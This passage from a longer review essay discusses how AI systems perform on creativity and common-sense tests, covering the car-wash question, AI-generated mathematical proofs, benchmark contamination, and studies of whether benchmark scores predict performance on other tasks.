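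Sternberg's group tried similar measures in real admissions, in the Kaleidoscope Project. *WICS*, a later paper from the group, reports that students admitted for these broader skills performed as well as other students, and that the measures also improved the prediction of leadership and active citizenship. The performance result shows that a college can use such measures without lowering its standards. It is weaker evidence that the measures predict grades, because an admissions office is unlikely to admit an applicant with very poor grades, even one who wrote an excellent story.

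### AI systems on creativity tests

A chatbot can list an almost unlimited number of uses for an everyday object, so researchers comparing it with a person can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on how they score them. Suppose a person thinks of three uses for a rope, which judges rate 4, 3 and 2 for originality, while a chatbot produces ten, rated 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The chatbot scores higher on the total (22 to 9) and on the best idea (5 to 4), but the person scores higher on the average (3 to 2.2).

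A 2023 study by Koivisto and Grassini dealt with this by limiting the chatbots to about as many ideas as people typically gave. The chatbots still scored higher on average than the 256 people, though the best human ideas matched or surpassed theirs. But people had only 30 seconds per object to think and type. Carolus and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a version with two minutes per object and instructions to give many ideas as well as good ones. As their title indicates, these changes helped people keep up.

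Repetition is hard to see in a creativity score. Vinchon and colleagues gave a standard creativity test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting 50 new chats with each. The models produced a great many ideas, but their stories were only of average creativity. Some were close copies, including one that reused Alice, the white rabbit, the smoking caterpillar and the wicked Queen of Hearts from Alice's Adventures in Wonderland. The researchers treated each chat as a separate test-taker, but 50 chats with one model are more like one person answering 50 times. An idea that looks original in one chat may therefore recur in many others.

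Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski (2025), in *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, found the same weakness in answers that scored extremely well. They asked ten graduate students, and ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions, to plan a study on an invented finding. In the scenario, introverted students order pizza with peppers and like rock music, extroverted students order eggplant and like chill-out music, and a colleague thinks the magnesium in eggplant is responsible. Two experienced psychologists rated the proposals without knowing that a machine had written some of them. ChatGPT's median score was 129 out of 130, and the students' was 105.

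The students' designs were more varied, however. They suggested food diaries, blood tests, a sample of vegans, and a choice between two rooms with different music. ChatGPT's designs always had exactly five steps and ended with a statistical analysis. One included a blood sample that was never used. The raters still found the procedures logical, and Eymann and colleagues suspect that the length and polish of the text hid such slips. A funder looking for a single competent proposal might reasonably have picked ChatGPT's, but the students would have been a better source of five different ideas.

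These models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the problems with counting ideas and with treating repeated runs as different people would affect a test of any model.

In the most recent of these studies, people still did better than AI at visual creativity. Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on the shapes and drew their favourites. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produced pictures from the same shapes. For some of these, the researchers added a human participant's idea to the prompt. Then 255 people rated the pictures without being told where they came from.

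The artists' pictures got the highest ratings, and the pictures the generator made without a human idea got the lowest. When the prompt included a human idea, the generator's pictures were rated almost as highly as those by people who were not artists, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rondini and colleagues conclude that current models are not capable of independent creative behavior. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one image generator, released in 2023 and designed to turn a description into a picture. Its pictures were dull when the description contained no idea. A language model might have supplied an idea as well as a person did, but the experiment did not test this.

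### Recombined ideas and new proofs

*Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2024) argues that generative AI re-sorts and recombines people's existing ideas, and that its products are easy to accept because they leave everyone's assumptions in place. Sternberg thinks that ideas which overturn those assumptions will probably come from people, "at least for a long time". In his account, great creators defy the crowd and are exceptionally good at recognising which problems are worth solving. His main worry is that people may lose creative skills if they leave the work to machines, and better machines would make that worry more pressing.

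Work can be original even if it recombines existing elements. A novel recombines familiar words, and a proof that a computer can check recombines a short list of axioms and rules. If recombination made work unoriginal, no mathematician would ever have had an original idea. Sternberg's claim is more interesting if it means that what AI systems produce stays close to what people have already done, because that could turn out to be false.

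Mathematical results from late 2026 suggest that it is false. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns, in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value, following the rules from there, and trying another value if that fails. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard when a solution may break a few rules. Even distinguishing a puzzle in which some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from one in which every solution breaks nearly all of them is "NP-hard", meaning that no fast method exists unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. The proof implies that for many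 practical optimisation problems, no fast method can give even slightly better approximate answers than the standard one.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. That night she texted Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", as he reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Researchers in this field use codes to write down a possible solution with enough redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. They already had the long code and the short code, and Moshkovitz said the new one was neither.

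OpenAI's staff do not seem to have supplied the idea. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Moshkovitz's verdict was a first impression. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI system, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Aaronson wrote the next day that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. An ugly construction can still be new, though, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed that this one works. Lean cannot check whether it is original, so we still depend on expert judges for that, as the Rainbow Project did for its stories.

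Other results came closer to defying the crowd because they contradicted what many experts believed. One concerns the multiplication of two square tables of numbers. With the school method, the number of steps grows with the cube of the tables' width (an exponent of 3), so doubling the width takes eight times as many steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2, which would require only four times as many. OpenAI's AI systems found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better, so doubling the width takes about 4.8 times as many steps at best.

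Sternberg could answer that all this is puzzle-solving. He cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished solving a field's agreed problems from the rare revolutions that replace those problems. Proving a conjecture solves an agreed problem, however strange the method. The new code might one day change how researchers think about computation, but they would have to understand it first, and Aaronson expects that understanding the new solutions could take years. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI only re-sorts existing ideas, but they don't yet show that it can start a revolution.

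### Choosing which problems matter

People chose all these problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them. In Neisser's terms, they are the purest kind of academic problem. The model's success shows that solving an academic problem can take great originality. It does not show whether an AI system would notice a problem nobody had pointed out, as the manager with the quarrelling employees had to.

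The success does count against a small part of the claim about choosing problems. A long proof consists of many smaller problems, and nobody told the model which of them to attempt. It had to find intermediate statements that were provable and useful, and most possible statements would not advance the proof. This is a kind of problem-finding, though people had set the goal it served.

Choosing the goal is different because there is nothing to check the choice against. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, notes that mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof but may disagree on which mathematics is interesting. Machine learning works well where a computer can mark the answers, and Tao finds current AI inadequate on many tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or lack data. In his view, solving problems was only ever a proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics. It worked well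 while proofs were scarce, because mathematicians who could solve hard problems usually had other abilities too. Similarly, a test score that is a useful sign of ability in people may be misleading when a machine takes the test.

Other mathematicians think choosing problems is the work that will remain for people. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to value judgment, vision and understanding over a record of theorems. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would give human authors credit for contributions such as choosing the problem and creating concepts, and subtract whatever standard AI tools can reproduce. But the new code may well count as a created concept, and if AI systems learn to choose good problems, Guo's rule would remove the credit for that too. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon surpass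 people at most or all aspects of mathematics.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it becomes. This is persuasive as a claim about authority, and no experiment could refute it. A brilliant adviser can tell a couple which house they will like, but the decision is still theirs. Sternberg, by contrast, makes a claim about ability when he says that great creators are good at recognising problems worth solving. An AI system might learn to do that even if people keep the final say.

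There is a little evidence that models can learn what people value. Rondini and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the pictures in their study. At first its originality ratings had almost no relation to people's (r = .13). After they showed it examples with human ratings, its ratings on all five measured qualities correlated with people's between .57 and .68. Predicting how people will rate a drawing is much easier than predicting which question will occupy a field for the next twenty years, but both depend on taste.

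In a direct test, experts would choose the most promising problems from a mix proposed by AI systems and by mathematicians, without knowing the source of each. Even this test could miss the ideas Sternberg cares about most. He cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who recommended that doctors wash their hands between patients. Other doctors derided the idea, and a panel of them would have given it a low score.

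## Common-sense questions put to AI systems

Common sense is everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that most people share and rarely state. Researchers have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s, and AI systems now do very well on most older tests of it. But in February 2026, eight months before an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, when a user wanted to wash a car, most leading models advised walking to the car wash. Experiments since then suggest that the models usually have the relevant knowledge but give it too little weight. Some also show that a correct answer to such a question can be misleading.

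### From McCarthy to HellaSwag

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker. People would tell it facts in a formal language, and it would work out the obvious consequences. McCarthy's main example was a man who is at his desk at home, has a car at home, and wants to get to the airport. The program should conclude that he needs to walk to the car and then drive. To do so, it needs facts that nobody bothers to mention, like the fact that he can't drive the car until he is in it. Researchers spent decades writing down such facts by hand and never came close to finishing.

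In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of this sort of knowledge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, for example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" means. A program that always picks the first noun gets one of the two right.

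Experts had written only a few hundred schemas, so in 2019 another group paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar problems, called WinoGrande. They then filtered out problems that a program could solve by word association. In "the lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for instance, the word "predators" is associated with lions regardless of the rest of the sentence. In HellaSwag, from the same year, the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a short description of an everyday event. A program wrote the wrong continuations, and the researchers kept those that fooled AI models but not people. People got over 95% right and the best models less than 50%.

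Filtering like this makes a test hard for the models used as the filter, but not necessarily for later models. GPT-4 scored about 95% on HellaSwag in 2023. Tang (2026) notes in *BrainBench* that leading models now come close to human scores on most of the older common-sense benchmarks.

### The car-wash question

The car-wash question spread on social media in mid-February 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

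Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* described a larger trial by the company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were wrong every time.

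Opper sells access to AI models, and the article recommends one of its products as a remedy, so the company had a commercial reason to make the problem look serious. However, it published the data from every run, and other testers got similar results. The more important weakness is that each model was tested only ten times. A model that is right 80% of the time has about one chance in nine of getting all ten right, so some of the five models may be less reliable than they look.

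The models that chose walking mostly wrote that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might have to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar got the first run right with the bizarre argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

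Like the practical problems on Sternberg and Wagner's list, the question leaves out a fact needed to solve it. It is otherwise an academic problem, and the user has narrowed the choice to two options. It tests a much smaller skill than the one the manager with the quarrelling employees needed.

### The pull of a short distance

The usual explanation for the wrong answers is that a short distance suggests walking so strongly that it outweighs the unstated condition. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on seven models whose internal probabilities researchers can read. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how much more probable each model made "walk" than "drive". For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

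In all seven models, the car-wash answers changed with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop answers (r = .80 to .97). The need to bring the car lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models weighed the need for the car against the short distance, whereas a model that treated the car as a requirement would favour driving at every distance.

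The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was more likely to recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. This was because it was less likely than the other models to recommend walking anywhere, not because it treated the car's presence as a requirement. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its odds of recommending walking over driving were only about 2.5 to 1. For the car wash, the odds were lower by a factor of about 12, at 1 to 5, which was enough to produce the right answer.

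This is good evidence about what influences the answer, but Li and colleagues measured the probabilities right after the question, before the models could reason. In Opper's trial, which required a written reason and used slightly different wording, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten runs. Reasoning helped other models when the blogger chorrocks tried a version of the question in chat apps in May 2026 (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with their "thinking" mode off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed either way. These were single runs, so the result for any one model could be luck.

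### Pairs of questions

GPT-OSS-120B's preference for driving shows that a model can answer the car-wash question correctly without properly taking the car into account. A test made up only of such questions has what psychologists call poor construct validity, because a model that habitually chooses the cautious option scores as well as one that understands the question.

Li and colleagues' solution resembles a Winograd schema. Someone who wants to wash a car should drive to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that recommends driving in both cases has not responded to the difference that matters. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 such pairs, most of which differ by only a word or two. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four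 agreed on what to do.

They then gave the pairs to ten models. The table shows how often some of them chose the cautious action, the equivalent of driving.

| | Hidden condition applies (cautious action is right) | Condition removed (cautious action is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

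All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the usual kind of question but came fourth when both versions were counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better overall than the human raters, even though the comparison favours people because the researchers chose the questions using those same raters' ratings.

The best models of mid-2026 had a fairly specific weakness, and these results do not suggest that they lacked common sense in general. When the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

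### Larger collections of everyday questions

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each based on a different kind of mistake. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away where someone will repair your boat. Another is whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. Tang gave the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and its smaller version shared last place at 39.7%. The models averaged 40% both in the boat-repair category and on questions about what someone can see from a given spot.

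Models have improved a lot, which these averages don't show. GPT-4o answered none of the boat-repair questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73% correctly. Developers have since released successors to the models Tang tested, so even the best scores are a poor guide to how well current systems would do.

BrainBench also has weaknesses as a test. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not check whether they are. Three questions received no correct answers from any model, and without human answers, it is hard to tell whether they are difficult or badly written. Tang states that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals are out of 300, which implies three times. Tang also reports that extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions by 26.7 percentage points and takes this as a sign of "overthinking". With three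 answers to each of the category's five questions, that drop amounts to four answers out of 15.

The lowest scores come from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't succeed but contain plenty of numbers to calculate with. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. To pass, a model had to point out the impossibility and not produce a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed, so these figures do not show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

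GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44% of cases. It pointed out the problem and declined in only 27%. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task, and they conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. That is probably right, but this evidence for it is weak because the follow-up questions were about cases where the model had already noticed the problem.

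The best record of progress is SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations. Its website lists a score of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. In November 2025 the top model was Gemini 3 Pro, with 76.4%. A year later it was Claude Fable, with 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people.

This result is effectively a tie, although the site presents it as a human lead. The gap is about four questions out of 213, and according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. Epoch AI also reproduces the standard instructions, which tell the model to reason step by step and that it always picks "the most realistic answer". Someone asking a chatbot about a car wash doesn't give it this hint. A tie on SimpleBench also doesn't prove that a model will do as well as people on other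 tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a paper from August 2026, is about whether common-sense scores predict anything else.

### Prompts and updates

A better prompt can get a model to answer the car-wash question correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six conditions. The model was never right when given only the question. When instructed to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. Having the model state the goal therefore helped more than giving it facts, which fits the idea that the models had the knowledge but were not using it.

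But the fix was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same four-part instructions worked in all 100 trials when used on their own. Inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, the instructions worked in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models and scored both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly helped, improving the model's ability to tell the two versions apart by four percentage points. In a fourth prompt, they told models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. This made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often when there was no reason for caution. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts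 greatly reduced failures on their benchmark, but every request in it contains a trap, so their result isn't evidence of whether the same prompts would make a model object to sensible requests.

A different problem arises when a question becomes famous, because the answer may end up in a model's training data or the model may find it online. *The Car Wash Test* describes an informal test in which Gemini 3 had already come across the question on the web. Chorrocks found that DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update. In April, its written reasoning reached the right answer but then treated the question as a riddle and switched to walking. Nobody outside the company knows whether the update targeted the question, and the improvement might have been chance, since the model was run only once each time.

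Researchers can test for memorisation by changing the details of a question. A model that has only memorised the answer about the car wash should still fail when the question is about tyres or boats. The low score on the tyre question in tests in July 2026 suggests that the underlying weakness remained after five months of publicity.

### Ambiguity and human error

Defenders of the models can argue that the car-wash question is a trick. People don't normally ask whether to walk to a car wash when their dirty car is at home, so a listener may look for an interpretation that makes the question sensible, such as that the car is already there. Wunderlich mocks Claude Opus 4.5 for suggesting that the user walk over and then drive the car through the wash, on the grounds that the car is at home, but the question does not specify where the car is.

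*The Car Wash Test* replies with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers mention whatever is relevant, so the user would have said if the car were somewhere unusual. This seems the more natural reading, though one sentence about where the car was parked would have removed the ambiguity. According to the same post, an early version of the question even left out that the user wanted to wash the car.

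But ambiguity is not the main explanation. A model that thought the car was already at the car wash would have no reason to discuss the fuel the user would save by leaving it behind. The models also had trouble with conditions of the car-wash type even though Li and colleagues had excluded questions on which their raters disagreed.

People also make this mistake. For Opper's article, the company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose driving. That is about as good as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. (Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but by the article's own figures it was 46.)

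Some of these people surely clicked without reading, since they had little reason to care. But a person who picks at random between two answers is right half the time, so random clicking could explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants did it. Quite a few probably read the question and made the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues' trained raters, who chose correctly in over 90% of cases, are a better guide to how people answer when they pay attention.

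Trick questions also fool people. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many university students say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. We conclude only that an obvious answer can stop people from checking, not that these students can't add. A benchmark made up entirely of such questions would give a poor impression of human arithmetic, much as Wu and colleagues' benchmark does of AI common sense.

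### Disagreement about common sense

Every test described so far has an answer key, which assumes that sensible people agree on the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), which appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, examined how much people agree. The study used 4,407 statements and answers from 2,046 people recruited online. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

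A statement counts as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they do. For example, 19 of 22 people (86%) agreed that experience is imperative to run a country. The researchers rescale this figure so that an even split counts as 0% and unanimity as 100%, which gives 73%. Of the 22 people, 21 (95%) correctly predicted the majority view. The statement's score is the geometric mean of the two figures, √(.73 × .95), or 83%. People were far more divided on other statements, such as "eighty percent of success is showing up," which only 12 of 21 agreed with.

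Nguyen and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves and calculated every statement's score in each. The scores correlated at only .60. Much of the disagreement between the halves is noise, because each had only about a dozen ratings per statement. With hundreds of ratings per statement, the halves would agree much more closely on which statements divide people. The individual answers are stronger evidence that people disagree about what is common sense, because adding participants would not make people unanimous about showing up.

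The researchers also estimated the scores that 35 AI models would give the statements, and the best of these correlated with the human scores at .43. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the .60, but that comparison understates how far the models fall short, because the .60 is between two half-samples, whereas they compared the models with the full sample, which is less noisy. By the standard formula for reliability, a model that matched the population's opinions perfectly would correlate with the full sample at about .87.

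They also scored each model as if it were one more participant, by how often it agreed with the majority and predicted the majority's view. On this measure, 25 of the 35 models were below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people, while the more capable Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Most of these models are now old. The measure is debatable because a model loses marks for rejecting a popular saying even if it gives good reasons and correctly predicts that most people will accept it. Claude 3 Opus did this with the saying about showing up. Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge have a similar weakness, though they reward agreement with experts rather than the general public.

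How much human disagreement undermines a benchmark depends on its subject. People agreed more about facts than about opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. Nobody seriously disputes that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase, or that walking to a car wash leaves the car behind. The 28.5% who chose walking had probably overlooked this and would change their minds once someone pointed it out. But people who disagree about whether experience is essential for running a country may still disagree after a long discussion.

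Answer keys for questions about social situations are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of common-sense benchmarks in which new raters disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers. If the raters are right and a quarter of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the best answer will score 75%, while one that always agrees with the designer will score 100%. A rise from 80% to 90% on such a test could mean that a model has more common sense, or only that it agrees with the designer more often.

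## Whether benchmark scores predict how AI systems do on other tasks

If a common-sense benchmark measures common sense, models that score well on it should also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Psychologists have long checked their tests this way, and AI researchers have recently begun to do the same. The AI researchers have found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It is harder to show that a benchmark predicts anything beyond what a model's general capability predicts.

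### Tests made for people

Suppose a medical graduate and an AI model both score 85% on a licensing exam. The exam doesn't test whether the graduate can calm a frightened patient or notice that a man is understating how much he drinks. The examiners can assume the graduate has some of these skills, because nearly everyone who can answer the questions has also spent years around patients. A model may have been trained on medical textbooks without ever dealing with patients, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has these skills.

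An exam's validity depends on which abilities occur together in people. Memorising the answers to ten thousand questions is harder for a person than learning the subject, so examiners can usually treat correct answers as a sign of understanding. That inference may fail for a model, because memorising the answers may be easier for it than learning the subject.

In 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published six principles for testing cognitive abilities in AI. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her post about a talk she gave at a large AI conference in 2025, also explains them. The principles come from research on animals and babies, whose minds psychologists can't assume work like an adult's. Mitchell says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in whatever they test, and run control experiments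 to rule out other explanations for a success. They should also vary the questions, ask how the system reaches its answers, and distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but fails to show it. She also advises them to study errors and take disappointing results seriously.

Mitchell's best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's face. Harder sums would not have exposed this, as long as the questioner knew the answers.

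Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a control of this kind on GPT-3 and later GPT models, using letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" When they put the alphabet in a new order or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before but the models did much worse.

In another study, Mitchell's group gave three newer models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the new grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models had received the colours as numbers, and one model based a rule on properties of those numbers, which a person looking at coloured squares could not have done. Accuracy can also understate ability, because models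 that received the grids as pictures sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid.

Mitchell concludes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. Her cases show that a score can mislead, but researchers have to compare many models on many tasks to learn how often that happens.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Few benchmark designers make such comparisons. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

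| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

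The 53.4% figure is generous because it counts as evidence designers' suggestions that their questions reflect what users want. Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

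Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle large numbers.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems on a test and has memorized the answers to 40% of them from its training data. It will score 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%. A better model that can solve 60% of the problems and has seen none of them will score 60% and rank below it. If both models had memorized the same 40%, both scores would be too high, but the better model would still come first. Contamination therefore distorts comparisons between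 models mainly when some have seen more of the test than others, but it distorts comparisons with people even when all the models have seen the same amount.

The standard example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of the ability to solve such problems. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that their training data included some of the original questions or close copies.

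Milder forms of contamination are harder to define. A model may piece an answer together from similar questions in its training data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A student who practises on past papers does much the same, and few people object when the exam is meant to test school arithmetic. The objection is stronger when a developer presents the score as evidence of general reasoning. Even if no question leaks, researchers tend to keep methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so over the years their methods become suited to that benchmark in particular.

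Benchmark designers can keep some questions secret, generate new ones, or add a "canary string", a unique line of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. These steps make a score a more trustworthy measure of how well a model answers that kind of question, but they don't establish that the score predicts anything else.

### Common-sense scores and eight other tasks

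Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict how models do on other tasks. They used 23 publicly downloadable models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT families. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

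Gevers and Daelemans tested each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two similar benchmarks, Social IQA (people's motives and reactions) and Physical IQA (how to use everyday objects). They also tested it on a revised version of each benchmark, in which researchers had reworded the questions or removed faulty ones, and on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. They counted the possible answer to which a model gave the highest probability as its choice, rather than having it write an answer.

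| Task | What the model has to judge | Questions (approx.) | Did common-sense scores improve predictions for a new model family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | What happens to objects in a series of actions | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, modestly |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies | 121 | On one of two measures |
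| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Yes, on the only usable measure |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

Some of the simple correlations were very high, such as .88 between WinoGrande and False Beliefs scores. But no benchmark's correlation with accuracy averaged above .38 across all eight tasks. A typical model moved about six places in the ranking of 23 between a benchmark and another task, compared with an average of seven to eight places if the second ranking were random. Picking a model for one of these tasks by its common-sense score would work only a little better than picking at random.

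The high correlations also need not have anything to do with common sense. Large towns have more bakeries and more dentists than small towns, but bakeries don't attract dentists. To find out whether the two are related apart from the size of the town, one can compare towns of the same size. Partial correlation does this statistically. If x is the benchmark, y the task and z general capability, it is

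r(xy, holding z constant) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²)).

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark correlates with a task at .60, and general capability correlates with the benchmark at .80 and with the task at .70. General capability alone would produce a correlation of .80 × .70 = .56 between the benchmark and the task. Subtracting this from .60 leaves .04, and dividing by √[(1 − .80²)(1 − .70²)] ≈ .43 gives a partial correlation of about .09. The benchmark therefore predicts 36% of the variation in the task across all models, but less than 1% among equally capable models.

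Gevers and Daelemans controlled for each model's size, family, and scores on three benchmarks that don't test common sense: one of grammar, one of graduate-level science, and one of mathematics and logic. After they also corrected for the number of comparisons, no correlation between a common-sense benchmark and another task remained statistically significant.

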